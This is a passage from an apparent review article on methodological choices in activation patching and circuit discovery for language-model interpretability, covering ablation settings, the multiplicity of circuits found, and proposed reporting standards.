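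CircuitKIT's defaults don't follow some of the advice. Causal patching and ablation can both miss redundant components. None of the six checks restores clean activations in a corrupted run, repeats the search on a model with random weights, or reports the distribution of scores over prompts. The robustness check does report results separately for each kind of corruption, which is closer to what the guides recommend than a single average.

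Defaults also don't remove the need to report settings. Seth and colleagues report main results of 1.00 for patching and 0.70 for ablation on IOI in GPT-2 small, using EAP-IG on heads and MLPs. A sample printout elsewhere in their paper, for the same model, task, algorithm and type of component, shows 0.97 and 0.33. The runs presumably used different circuit sizes or numbers of prompts. The printout gives the circuit size (46) but not the number of prompts, so pasting it into a paper would not give readers enough to reproduce the result.

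### A default that one study could not afford to vary

Nadaf's library, reward-lens, extends patching to reward models, which score answers. It uses a preferred answer and a rejected answer to the same question as the clean and corrupted inputs. It offers noising (the default), denoising and zero ablation, and its documentation explains when to use each.

Nadaf used about 695 pairs of answers per model for most measurements, but patched only the first pair in each of three categories: helpfulness, correctness and safety. At about 30 minutes per pair, patching all 600 pairs in these categories would have taken roughly 300 hours per model. Nadaf states this limitation and treats the figures for each category as estimates from single examples. Patching a random sample of ten pairs per category would have taken about 15 hours per model and given some idea of how much the results vary within each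 category.

The library also relaxes the requirement, which the guides treat as basic, that both inputs have the same number of tokens. Two answers to a question rarely do, so the library copies activations position by position and cuts off the excess. Patching at the positions of the shared question changes nothing, because the activations there are identical in both runs. Any effect must therefore come from the answers, where the tenth token of one may be unrelated to the tenth token of the other.

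This could explain some surprisingly large effects. Replacing every activation with its value from the rejected answer would change the reward by exactly the gap between the two answers' rewards. That gap averaged 6.4 for helpfulness pairs in one of the models, but patching the first MLP layer alone changed the reward by 30.3. Unless the pair had an unusually wide gap, the patch probably disrupted the model's processing of the answer instead of transferring the rejected answer's quality. Denoising the same layer would have been a useful check. If it also lowered the rejected answer's reward, the patch would be disruptive in general.

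### One library, thousands of circuits

A shared library makes results comparable only if its users also choose the same settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested how much the settings matter, using AutoCircuit, the library Miller and colleagues released with their study of faithfulness. For the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Mahale varied seven choices, including the search objective, the ablation, the corrupted prompts and the metric, and took every option from a published implementation.

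Of the 15,840 combinations in the grid that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required score. Half of all pairs of these circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04 or less, and only 1% exceeded 0.8.

The 0.04 overstates the disagreement, because the circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and about a third had only 10. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely inside one of 1,000, their Jaccard index is 0.01, even though the two are compatible.

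To compare conclusions instead of edges, Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about the model, of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act. The rule classified the behaviour as depending mainly on early, middle or late layers, and the circuit as sparse or spread out. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers (41% of circuits), and the second most common placed it in late layers (28%).

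Matching the metric reduced disagreement more than matching any other single choice, but pairs with the same metric still disagreed 59% of the time. This suggests that one good default, such as logit difference, would not be enough to make circuit papers comparable. Careful researchers might disagree less often, since the grid gives every published option equal weight, including ones the guides advise against.

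Mahale's strictest comparison removes the effect of size by using only circuits with the same number of edges and only the part of the statement about layers. Pairs of these circuits disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes.

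## Which choices still have no standard, and how much do they matter?

The advice on corrupted prompts, metrics and directions still leaves experimenters with many decisions. Miller and colleagues define an ablation experiment by six choices. The claim being tested largely settles two of them, the direction and the set, but researchers have not agreed on how to make the other four: granularity, component type, replacement value and token positions. They also have not agreed on several settings outside the six, such as how many layers to patch at once and how a search algorithm should estimate effects.

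### What counts as one part

A circuit's apparent size depends on what you count. The IOI circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, or 18%. Wang and colleagues also specify the token positions at which each head matters, and by that count the circuit is 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position.

Edges can also be counted in more than one way. An attention head has three inputs: queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and values, which determine what it copies. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, the figure Mahale uses, if each input gets a separate edge. If the three inputs share one edge, the same formula gives 11,611. A circuit of 1,000 edges would be 3% of the first graph and 9% of the second.

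Granularity also determines which components a test leaves intact. Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads, so they measured 87% faithfulness with every MLP layer working normally. When they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% therefore shows how well the chosen heads work when the MLPs are intact.

### Nodes, edges and paths

How far a patch spreads depends on whether it targets a node, an edge or a path. *Node patching* replaces a component's output for everything that reads it, while *edge patching* replaces it for only one reader. *Path patching*, in its general form, changes a single route from the input to the output without changing other routes, even those that share components with it.

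An invented model shows the difference. Component A writes 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. B copies A, C writes the sum of A and B, and the output is A + B + C. On the clean prompt, the output is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The table shows the results of patching in A's corrupted value.

| Patch | Routes from A that change | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 |
| Node A | All four | 0 |
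| Edge from A to B | A→B→output and A→B→C→output | 2 |
| Path A→B→output | That one only | 3 |

After the path patch, C still receives the clean value of B while the output receives the corrupted one. This can't happen in an ordinary run, because B has only one value. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) solves this by "treeifying" the network. The method copies every component whose output goes to several places, so that each destination has its own copy, and repeats this back to the input. Each path then starts from its own copy of the input, which the experimenter can set to either the clean or the corrupted prompt.

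Paths can express hypotheses that nodes cannot. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. One hypothesis was that these heads take the token they copy straight from the input, with no contribution from the first-layer heads. Disabling the first-layer heads could not test this, because the induction heads also need one of them to find the right token. The team instead corrupted only the paths that the hypothesis called unimportant and measured the average absolute change in the model's loss on each token. They compared this with the change from corrupting every path through the induction heads:

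$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change from corrupting the unimportant paths}}{\text{change from corrupting all of them}}$$

The hypothesis explained 64.1% of the effect. When the team also allowed paths in which a first-layer head processes the copied token itself, the figure rose to 86.2%. Similar claims about all three inputs of the induction heads at once explained only 48.6%.

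The drawback is the number of paths. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths over 12 layers, before counting token positions. Miller and colleagues left path experiments out of their comparison, noting that they are often intractable.

The term "path patching" also causes confusion. Wang and colleagues introduced it for changing what one head sends to chosen later components, directly or through MLPs but not through other heads. Miller and colleagues classify this as edge patching in a graph whose only nodes are attention heads. A paper that uses path patching therefore needs to state where its paths start and end, and whether the MLPs along them respond to the patch.

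### The same circuit under different tests

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, which left intact some connections outside the circuit, such as those from the previous token heads to the name movers. Miller and colleagues' edge-level test also ablates these connections. It raised the score to nearly 150% even though it removes more of the model, presumably because some of the extra connections had been reducing the model's preference for the right answer.

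In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the stricter test instead lowered the accuracy of circuits for the word-copying task by up to 85 percentage points. Readers therefore cannot correct a node-level score by a typical amount, because even the sign of the correction depends on the circuit.

The effect of the choice of token positions is just as unpredictable. Miller and colleagues compared tests that keep a component only at the tokens named in the circuit with tests that treat it the same way at every token. For IOI, treating every token the same way consistently lowered the score. For the circuit that completes Python documentation, keeping components only at the named tokens lowered the score sharply, which suggests that the model does significant computation for this task at tokens outside the published circuit.

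The replacement value can decide whether a circuit passes. In one study, researchers located where the 2.8-billion-parameter model Pythia recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced all activations outside the circuit with dataset means, the model often chose the right sport. It never did when they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, which pushed the model towards a specific wrong answer. Ablating the whole model gave about 33% accuracy with means, which is chance, and 0% with the other athlete's activations. Readers need these baselines to interpret either score. The original study aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not to isolate a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute it.

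### How many prompts make an average

A description of mean ablation is incomplete if it names the dataset but not the number of sentences averaged, because the IOI circuit's score rises with that number. Averaging only about four sentences reproduces the published score of 87%.

The rise probably occurs because an average over four sentences still contains traces of the particular names in them, so it pushes the model towards those names instead of just removing information. The small number of sentences may have been an accident. The public IOI code divides the requested number among the templates, so requesting 100 sentences with 15 templates gives six or seven for each average.

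Unlike most of the choices in this section, the size of the reference set has a natural answer. Experimenters can enlarge the set until the score stops changing, since they have no interest in how a circuit behaves when the activations around it reflect four arbitrary sentences.

### Patching several layers at once

Meng and colleagues located factual recall by restoring a sliding window of adjacent MLP layers. To test how much the window itself contributes to the result, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a whole window at once with the sum of the effects of restoring each of its layers alone. For example, a window of five centred on layer 4 covers layers 2 to 6. They used GPT-2 XL and, like Meng and colleagues, corrupted the prompts with noise and measured probability.

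| Layers in the window | Peak effect, relative to the sum of single-layer effects |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Patching single layers produced only a weak peak, at layer 15, so much of the sharp localisation appeared only when several layers were patched together. Zhang and Nanda suggest that patching a window of layers may stop corrupted information from entering between the restored layers, and that several layers may jointly perform a step that none can perform alone.

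The probability scale probably adds to the inflation. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, the corrupted run has a logit difference of −4, and restoring any one of five layers adds exactly 1 to it. Restoring one layer raises the probability of the right answer by 0.03, so the five single-layer effects sum to 0.15. Restoring all five together raises it by 0.71, nearly five times as much, even though the layers don't interact. The scale can't be the whole explanation, because across metrics, corruptions and window sizes, the window's peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the single-layer effects.

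Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first, and using windows only when the single-layer effects seem small. A window result supports a claim about the group of layers, not about the layer at its centre. Wide windows also make an effect harder to locate, because if only one layer mattered, every ten-layer window that included it would show the effect.

### Settings inside the search algorithm

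Researchers who use a fast approximation to patching face another set of choices. Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits with seven combinations of three settings:

- *The estimator.* The options are EAP, EAP-IG with blended inputs, EAP-IG with blended activations, and a version that averages the gradient at only the clean and corrupted end points.
- *The aggregation.* The algorithm can combine an edge's scores by taking their sum or their median.
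- *The replacement value.* It can be the activation from the corrupted prompt, a mean, or a separate mean for each token position.

They compared each circuit with the "median circuit", the most typical of the seven, using the Jaccard index. The table gives the results for two combinations of task and model.

| Estimator | Aggregation | Replacement | Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | IOI, GPT-2 small |
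|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Sum | Corrupted | 0.42 (23 edges) | 0.39 (12 edges) |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted | 0.10 (17) | 0.04 (5) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted | 0.09 (10) | 1.00 (20) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean | 1.00 (28) | 1.00 (20) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Mean by position | 0.30 (33) | 0.78 (21) |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted | 0.57 (16) | 1.00 (20) |
| End points only | Sum | Corrupted | 0.42 (16) | 0.70 (19) |

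The effect of a setting can depend on the model. In the Llama model, changing the replacement value from the mean to the corrupted activation reduced the overlap from 1.00 to 0.57. Also changing the aggregation from sum to median reduced it to 0.09, meaning the 10-edge circuit shared three edges with the 28-edge one. In GPT-2 small, the same two changes made no difference, but blending activations instead of inputs left only one edge in common.

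However, the Llama circuits are weak evidence about the model's mechanism. Six of the seven greater-than circuits disagreed with the full model on 19 or 20% of prompts, whether they had 10 edges or 28. On IOI, the circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and one with 3 edges did exactly as well as one with 12. If adding edges doesn't change the output, they may contribute almost nothing, and a search has no good basis for selecting one set over another.

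The circuits also agree more than the lowest figures suggest. Méloux and colleagues varied all the settings together for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and the most common edge, from the MLP in layer 10 to the output, appeared in 92% of the circuits.

The choice between an approximation and exact patching can matter more than any setting of the approximation. In the larger models tested in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found by exact patching kept 79 to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG, an approximation, kept 2 to 15%. The cutoff for including an edge mattered less for that paper's conclusions. Moving it one step up or down changed the circuits' size by a factor of two or three, but how well the edges specific to one group of words worked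 for other groups changed by at most 5.5 percentage points.

### Varying everything together

Mahale's study of GPT-2 small on IOI is the broadest test of how these choices combine. Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main experiment and drafted an abstract for each possible outcome, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The grid covered seven search objectives, seven ablations, four kinds of corrupted prompt, four metrics, three score thresholds, two prompt variants and five random seeds. The plan had 18,480 combinations, fewer than the full product of these options because some ablations don't use a corrupted prompt. One search objective crashed every time, so only 15,840 ran.

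Mahale's statements combine three layer bands with three size classes, which gives nine possibilities. The *flip rate* is the probability that two different combinations lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations give statement $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If three of four combinations gave "early" and one gave "late", three of the six pairs would disagree, and the flip rate would be 50%. With nine statements, the maximum rate is about 89%, which occurs when all nine are equally common. Mahale's 73% is about four fifths of that maximum.

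The metric affected the statements most. Fixing any one of the other six choices left the rate above 70%, and fixing the seed, which selects the prompts, made almost no difference. However, the metric explained less than 1% of the variation in circuit size, while the ablation and the corrupted prompts together explained 79%.

#### Half the combinations produced nothing

The 52% of combinations that produced no acceptable circuit were spread very unevenly over the metrics:

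| Metric | Combinations kept | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 68% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 78% |

Comprehensiveness usually measures how much removing the circuit damages performance, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness accounts for a quarter of the planned grid but 52% of the surviving circuits.

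This imbalance also affects the 59% flip rate that remained after Mahale held the metric constant. That rate weights all same-metric pairs equally, and by these counts about 77% of those pairs use comprehensiveness and 8% use logit difference. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how far researchers would agree if they all adopted logit difference, as the guides recommend.

#### Why the pooled figures mislead

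Most of the disagreement comes from circuit size. A 10-edge circuit and a 10,000-edge circuit get different statements almost automatically, because one is sparse and the other is spread out. The flip rate falls to 57% when the statements cover only layers, not size. It falls to 27% in Mahale's strictest comparison, which also compares only circuits of the same size.

Controlling for size also reverses the comparison with random circuits. Across all sizes, statements from discovered circuits flipped more often than those from random circuits with the same mix of sizes (73% against 68%), but at equal size they flipped less often (27% against 42%). Mahale concludes that the discovered circuits do carry information.

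Even the comparison at equal size averages over very different cases:

| Edges in the circuit | Number of circuits | Flip rate, discovered | Flip rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
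| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

A random circuit of 1,000 edges touches every head and MLP, so it always leads to the same statement and its perfect stability is meaningless. The comparison with chance is therefore informative only for the smaller circuits. Discovered circuits also touch every head and MLP at 5,000 edges.

The 27% is misleadingly low because these very large circuits supply about 40% of the same-size pairs, and none of those pairs disagree. Without them, the table's figures give a flip rate of about 45% for circuits of up to 2,000 edges, which are the ones people would want to read as explanations. That is lower than 73%, but two defensible analyses still often disagree about where in the model the behaviour is located.

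### Are the different circuits interchangeable?

The disagreement would matter less if the circuits all performed the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports the idea that they do, since its circuits had different edges but worked about equally well on one another's data. If a search picks one of many equivalent circuits, the flip rate measures only which one it happened to pick.

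Mahale tested this by checking which prompts each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits tended to be equally accurate and agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but that was barely above chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every size, even though raw agreement rose from 52% for the least accurate circuits to 92% for the most accurate.

This shows that the circuits in Mahale's grid are not interchangeable, but many of them are poor. The least accurate scored about 51%. That is no better than guessing if a circuit counts as right whenever it prefers the correct name to the other one, and two circuits that guess will disagree at random. Such circuits could still pass the comprehensiveness threshold, because removing a circuit can damage the model even if the circuit can't do the task alone. For the most accurate circuits, the low kappa means that their few mistakes fell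 on different prompts, which could happen if the circuits share a mechanism but differ in minor edges.

The studies also varied different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the words in the prompts and kept the search, the ablation and the metric fixed, while Mahale changed the method. One method could repeatedly find equivalent circuits even if different methods find circuits that are not equivalent.

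Mahale's figures come from one model and one task, and Mahale considers it unpredictable whether they would rise or fall in a larger model. A smaller replication on Pythia-160M had been registered but not run when the paper appeared in August 2026. The grid contains only the options that the software library offers, so it leaves out methods such as optimal ablation.

### Recommended defaults or a method for each question

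Researchers disagree about whether to standardize the remaining choices. As defaults, Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring logit difference, starting with single layers, and replacing tokens instead of adding noise. Miller and colleagues prescribe no general method because they think the ablation partly defines the task that the circuit has to perform.

Their best evidence comes from a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that reports the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head reads each token's position directly from the input. The positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the value on this edge with its value from another prompt changes nothing, and the edge looks unnecessary. Setting the value to zero destroys the position information, and the program fails. Whether the edge belongs in the circuit depends on whether working out the positions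 is part of the task. Knowing more about the model couldn't settle this, because the program is already completely known.

Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three search algorithms on this model and another compiled model. The algorithms replaced activations with those from other prompts, but the circuits treated as correct were those required under zero ablation, and the algorithms appeared to miss edges. Miller and colleagues changed the correct circuits to match the replacement method and made all three algorithms work on edges. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

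They draw the same conclusion for IOI. A researcher should use zero ablation if the circuit is meant to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and means over IOI-like sentences if the aim is to learn how the model picks the right name, given that it will output one. However, means over ordinary web text would also remove most of the signal that a name comes next, so the reference dataset determines the question being studied as much as the type of ablation does. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly treat the dataset as part of the behaviour being explained.

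Two of Miller and colleagues' recommendations apply to every experiment. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of edges, the test should ablate edges, and if the description names token positions, the test should be specific to those positions. The IOI circuit was described as a set of edges, but its original test did not ablate edges.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and Nanda object to noise and probability mostly because these choices can cause measurement errors. No researcher wants to know which heads matter when the model's internal state is unlike any that text produces, or wants a metric that cannot register a negative head. Defaults can therefore prevent these errors without restricting what anyone can study. They also leave room for choice where the question calls for it, since Zhang and Nanda advise corrupting different tokens to trace different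 information.

A default ablation would be harder to justify. If everyone used means over three-name sentences, IOI scores would be easier to compare, but no one would learn how the model decides that a name should come next. Still, researchers can defend an ablation as right for their question only if they state the question before they see the scores. Otherwise, they could try zeros, means and activations from other prompts, report whichever gives the highest faithfulness, and always find a question that suits it afterwards.

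## What would a reporting standard require?

Three proposals from 2026 go further than a standard that only lists the settings a paper must disclose. Lin and Liu want authors to state what must be true for their conclusion to follow. Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep checking results after publication. Mahale wants anyone who files a circuit as regulatory evidence to measure how often other reasonable analyses reach the same conclusion.

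| Proposal | What the author does | Who checks | What it would catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | States the type of claim and its assumptions | Conference reviewers | Causal conclusions with unstated assumptions | Coding errors and undisclosed settings |
| Lan and colleagues | Releases prompts, code and settings | Volunteers and professional auditors | Results that don't reproduce or that change with the metric | Problems in papers that nobody examines |
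| Mahale | Lists the defensible settings and runs them all | The body that assesses the filing | Conclusions that depend on the settings | Errors common to all the settings |

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu borrow their rule from econometrics, where authors who claim that one thing caused another have to explain why their data support that conclusion. Economists call this explanation an *identification strategy*. For interpretability papers, Lin and Liu ask for five disclosures:

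1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Some evidence suggests that stating the type of claim would help. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence allowed. The paper attributes this to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

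For activation patching, Lin and Liu name three assumptions:

- **Circuit completeness:** the components under study account for every causal pathway behind the behaviour. A backup head outside the proposed circuit would violate this.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** the patch does not switch on a parallel pathway that is normally dormant.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the metric reflects the property of interest. Logit difference fails here if it rises only because the patch broke the model.

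A large patching effect doesn't establish any of these, because it could have travelled through a dormant pathway.

Lin and Liu apply their rule to the IOI paper, which would have had to list all three assumptions and test the first two. The IOI circuit failed the hardest version of its completeness test, so Wang and colleagues would have had to say that completeness held only approximately, and how much of their claim still held. Lin and Liu also fault them for not addressing the concern about parallel pathways that Makelov and colleagues raised. This is unfair, because the IOI paper came out a year earlier and patched whole heads, while the concern was about directions inside a component. Still, writing the assumption down might have prompted someone to test it sooner.

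The rule requires little experimental work. An author can satisfy the fourth disclosure by describing a finding that would count against the assumption, without looking for it. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Lin and Liu ask authors to test or stress at least one core assumption. A paper could do all this without reporting its noise level or number of prompts, so a reporting standard would also need a list of settings to report.

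### Checking after publication

Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of how small networks learn group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic. A third study found that both were partly right but that differences in their methods made them hard to compare. Better disclosure would have made those differences easier to see, but researchers would still have had to compare the studies.

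One proposal is a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms that don't fit into a paper. Users would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising them. Software would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. If someone showed that an assumption was false, the software would mark the dependent claims as doubtful and alert anyone following those claims.

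Their paper includes ten steps for auditing a patching study. The auditor:

1. defines the behaviour and the hypotheses;
2. collects the model version, code, prompts, seeds and metrics;
3. checks that the prompts are relevant and leak no answers;
4. confirms that the corrupted prompts are natural and change the behaviour;
5. checks that the metric fits the hypothesis;
6. checks that the patched components fit the claim;
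7. measures the clean and corrupted baselines;
8. reproduces some of the results;
9. varies the metric, corruption, seeds and prompts;
10. reviews the causal interpretation, including negative and redundant components.

They illustrate a similar audit with an imaginary model that flags descriptions of heart attack symptoms as urgent. The auditors reproduce the main results and find nothing wrong with the corrupted prompts, but notice that the only metric used was the probability of "urgent". When they use the logit difference between "urgent" and "non urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have a negligible or negative effect, so they reject the claim. A reviewer could spot the choice of metric from the paper, but would need the model, code and prompts to find out that it changed the result.

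The closest precedent for a patching standard is MIAME, a list of minimum disclosures for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Lan and colleagues also cite GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, which is more like an audit. These examples show that other fields could agree on standards, but Lan and colleagues don't present evidence that either standard improved research.

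The platform would depend on volunteers, and Lan and colleagues say they have not yet recruited any. They hope that public portfolios of reviews would give researchers a career reason to take part. They also built a small tool that uses a language model to check written explanations against ten criteria. A toy explanation of an IOI circuit met all but two, which concerned repeated random seeds and how the search broke ties. The tool assesses only whether the text offers evidence, so a badly run check could still pass.

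### Counting the analyses that agree

Mahale's rule is for companies that file technical documentation under the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to describe "the general logic of the AI system". It does not ask for circuits, but a provider could offer one as evidence. Mahale argues that such evidence is worth something only if a second analyst would file something compatible. The procedure has five steps:

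1. List the analysis choices and every option that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each.
2. Publish fixed code that turns any circuit into a claim, without using a language model.
3. Run all the combinations and calculate the share that gives the most common claim.
4. Accept the claim if that share is high enough.
5. Report the share, the flip rate, how many combinations each option eliminated, and the results within groups such as circuits of equal size.

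If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations that produce a claim give claim $c$, and $\alpha$ is the disagreement that the regulator tolerates, the condition is

$$\pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N} \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose 85 of 100 combinations place a behaviour in early layers and 15 place it in late layers. Then $\pi^*$ is 0.85, which passes at a tolerance of 20% but fails at 10%. In Mahale's study the share was 41%. Even the vaguest statement, which had only two possible versions, reached 73%, so it also failed at 20%.

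The regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right, which makes the rule attractive. But it has several loopholes:

- The condition depends on the most common claim, not the one in the filing. In the example, a company could file "late layers" and pass. Using the share that supports the filed claim would fix this.
- Combinations that produce no circuit drop out of the calculation. If Mahale had counted them, the 41% would have been 20%.
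- The company writes the list of settings. Requiring citations keeps out absurd options but doesn't stop the company from omitting inconvenient ones.
- A vague claim passes easily. If the code turned every circuit into "the model uses several components", the share would be 100%.

A regulator could address the last two by publishing its own list of settings and its own code, but then it would have to judge the methods after all.

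The rule could also require a lot of computation. Mahale says the measurement takes little computation compared with the sweep that produced the circuits, but most analysts would not have run a sweep. Mahale's sweep took 1,320 circuit searches on a small model.

Regulators may also want to know that a model *lacks* a dangerous mechanism. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes verifying such claims as a largely unsolved problem, even for models with public weights. Agreement among analyses would not prove that the mechanism is absent, since they could all miss it.

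### Objections to reporting rules

One objection to a reporting standard is that checklists create false rigour, since a study can pass every check and still be wrong. Lan and colleagues reply that an audit should be one consideration among many, and that nobody should trust the guidelines until researchers have tested them in practice. This is sensible, but a regulator with many filings to review may still treat a pass as proof that a study is sound. Requiring studies to report the result of each check, not just that it was done, would reduce this risk. For example, a study would report "Random heads scored between −0.03 and 0.04" instead of "Random controls: yes", so that readers could judge the result.

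A requirement to state assumptions could lead authors to write boilerplate instead of thinking. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should distinguish substantive assumptions from perfunctory ones. This puts the burden on reviewers, and Lin and Liu's rule makes boilerplate easy to write. For example, "We assume that patching activates no dormant pathways" would fit any patching paper. A stricter rule could require authors to name, for each assumption, the components involved and a specific result that would contradict it.

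One objection is that it is too early for standards. Lan and colleagues reply that they want to start a process of drafting and revision, not impose a finished framework, and that general methods such as activation patching are likely to last. The objection is strong against requiring a standard ablation but much weaker against requiring researchers to disclose their choices, since disclosure helps them find out which choices matter.

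One objection is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu reply that their rule covers only papers that use causal language, so authors can avoid it by wording their results differently. This could encourage authors to replace "causes" with "is involved in" while readers draw the same conclusion. A better reply is that patching is an intervention, so even an engineer who reports that a patch changed the output is making a causal claim about that patch. The engineer needs the additional assumptions to explain how the unpatched model works.

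### What conferences require now

Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, three large machine-learning conferences, to add their rule to existing submission checklists. NeurIPS (2026) already rejects papers that omit its checklist. None of the checklist's 16 questions mentions patching or identification, and it requires a full set of assumptions only for theoretical results. In the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines, only the discussion of theory papers covers whether assumptions are appropriate.

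Some of the general guidance comes close to what Lin and Liu want. Under "Limitations", NeurIPS advises authors to point out strong assumptions and how robust the results are when those assumptions fail. Under "Statistical Significance", it asks them to state which sources of variability their error bars capture. For a patching experiment, a careful answer would include whether the researchers resampled prompts or whole templates. However, authors may answer "no" if they justify it, and NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection.

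Other venues also rely on general rules. ICLR lets authors include a reproducibility statement but doesn't require one. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for computational linguistics conferences, bases its checklist largely on the 2021 NeurIPS one. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) calls for tiered disclosure for safety claims about the most advanced models, but this is still a proposal.

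Replications now have a better outlet because NeurIPS has made an existing reproducibility challenge an official track (*Call for Reproducibility Papers*, 2026). The track accepts confirmations as well as failures to reproduce, which are among the results Lan and colleagues want to collect. But the original paper must date from 2025 or later, so a replication of only the 2022 IOI study would not qualify.

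Individual laboratories may have internal rules, but there is no sign of a shared standard.

### A sample record for one experiment

The example record below combines recommendations from several guides and papers and is **not an existing standard**. It describes an invented experiment, with invented results, that patches one name mover head, 9.9, in GPT-2 small.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Causal: on these IOI sentences, the output of head 9.9 at the last token carries information that the model uses to choose between the two names |
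| Model and code | GPT-2 small; checkpoint, library versions, seeds and link to the code |
| Prompts | 600 sentences from 15 templates, 300 in each name order. Example: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle to". The model prefers the right name on 594; the other 6 remain in the data |
| Corruption | Three unrelated names, each one token long: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a bottle to" |
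| Component | Output of head 9.9 at the last token, before its projection into the residual stream. The patch replaces this output; all later components respond normally |
| Direction | Denoising and noising |
| Mean log probabilities (right name, other name) | Clean −0.7, −4.2; corrupted −8.0, −8.0; denoised −6.7, −8.1; noised −0.9, −4.0 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | Corrupted 3.8; denoised 3.1; noised 0.03 |
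| Effect, as a share of the gap in logit difference | Denoising 0.40; noising 0.11 |
| Aggregation | Ratio of means. For denoising: 95% interval 0.33 to 0.47, resampling whole templates; per-prompt quartiles 0.27 and 0.55; BABA 0.43, ABBA 0.37 |
| Code checks | Patching in the head's own activation: 0.00. Patching the whole residual stream at every token: 1.00 |
| Controls | 20 random heads outside the IOI circuit: −0.03 to 0.04 in both directions. Denoising with an activation from a sentence with different names: 0.01 |
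| Other settings | The head beats all 20 random heads in 10 of 12 combinations of three corruptions, two directions and two metrics. Both exceptions use Gaussian noise and KL divergence |
| Assumptions | (1) The patch activates no dormant pathway. Not tested; the claim would be in doubt if the effect vanished when later neurons stayed within their natural range. (2) Logit difference reflects the choice of name. Supported: denoising raises the right name's log probability by 1.3 and barely changes the other's |
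| Scope | One head, one model and these templates. No claim about other heads or about a complete circuit |

The controls follow *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), which compares each patch with patches of random heads and with patches that use activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens. If the effect persists with different tokens, the activation must carry something more general than the particular words. Here the effect disappears, as expected for a head that copies a specific name.

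The row on other settings applies Mahale's idea to a single head and reports 83% agreement. It also meets a request from Méloux and colleagues, who want authors to justify their settings and disclose when a mechanism appears only under some of them.

Denoising raises the right name's typical probability only from about 0.0003 to 0.0012, so a reader who saw only probabilities might dismiss the head. Restoring the head's clean activation in the corrupted run recovers 40% of the gap, but corrupting it in the clean run removes only 11%, perhaps because other heads compensate. A paper that reported only one of these figures could make the head look central or marginal.

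A claim about one head doesn't depend on circuit completeness, so it isn't listed among the assumptions. A record for a whole circuit would have to include it, along with the number of edges, the faithfulness formula, what the test ablated, and how much the circuit changed under resampling.
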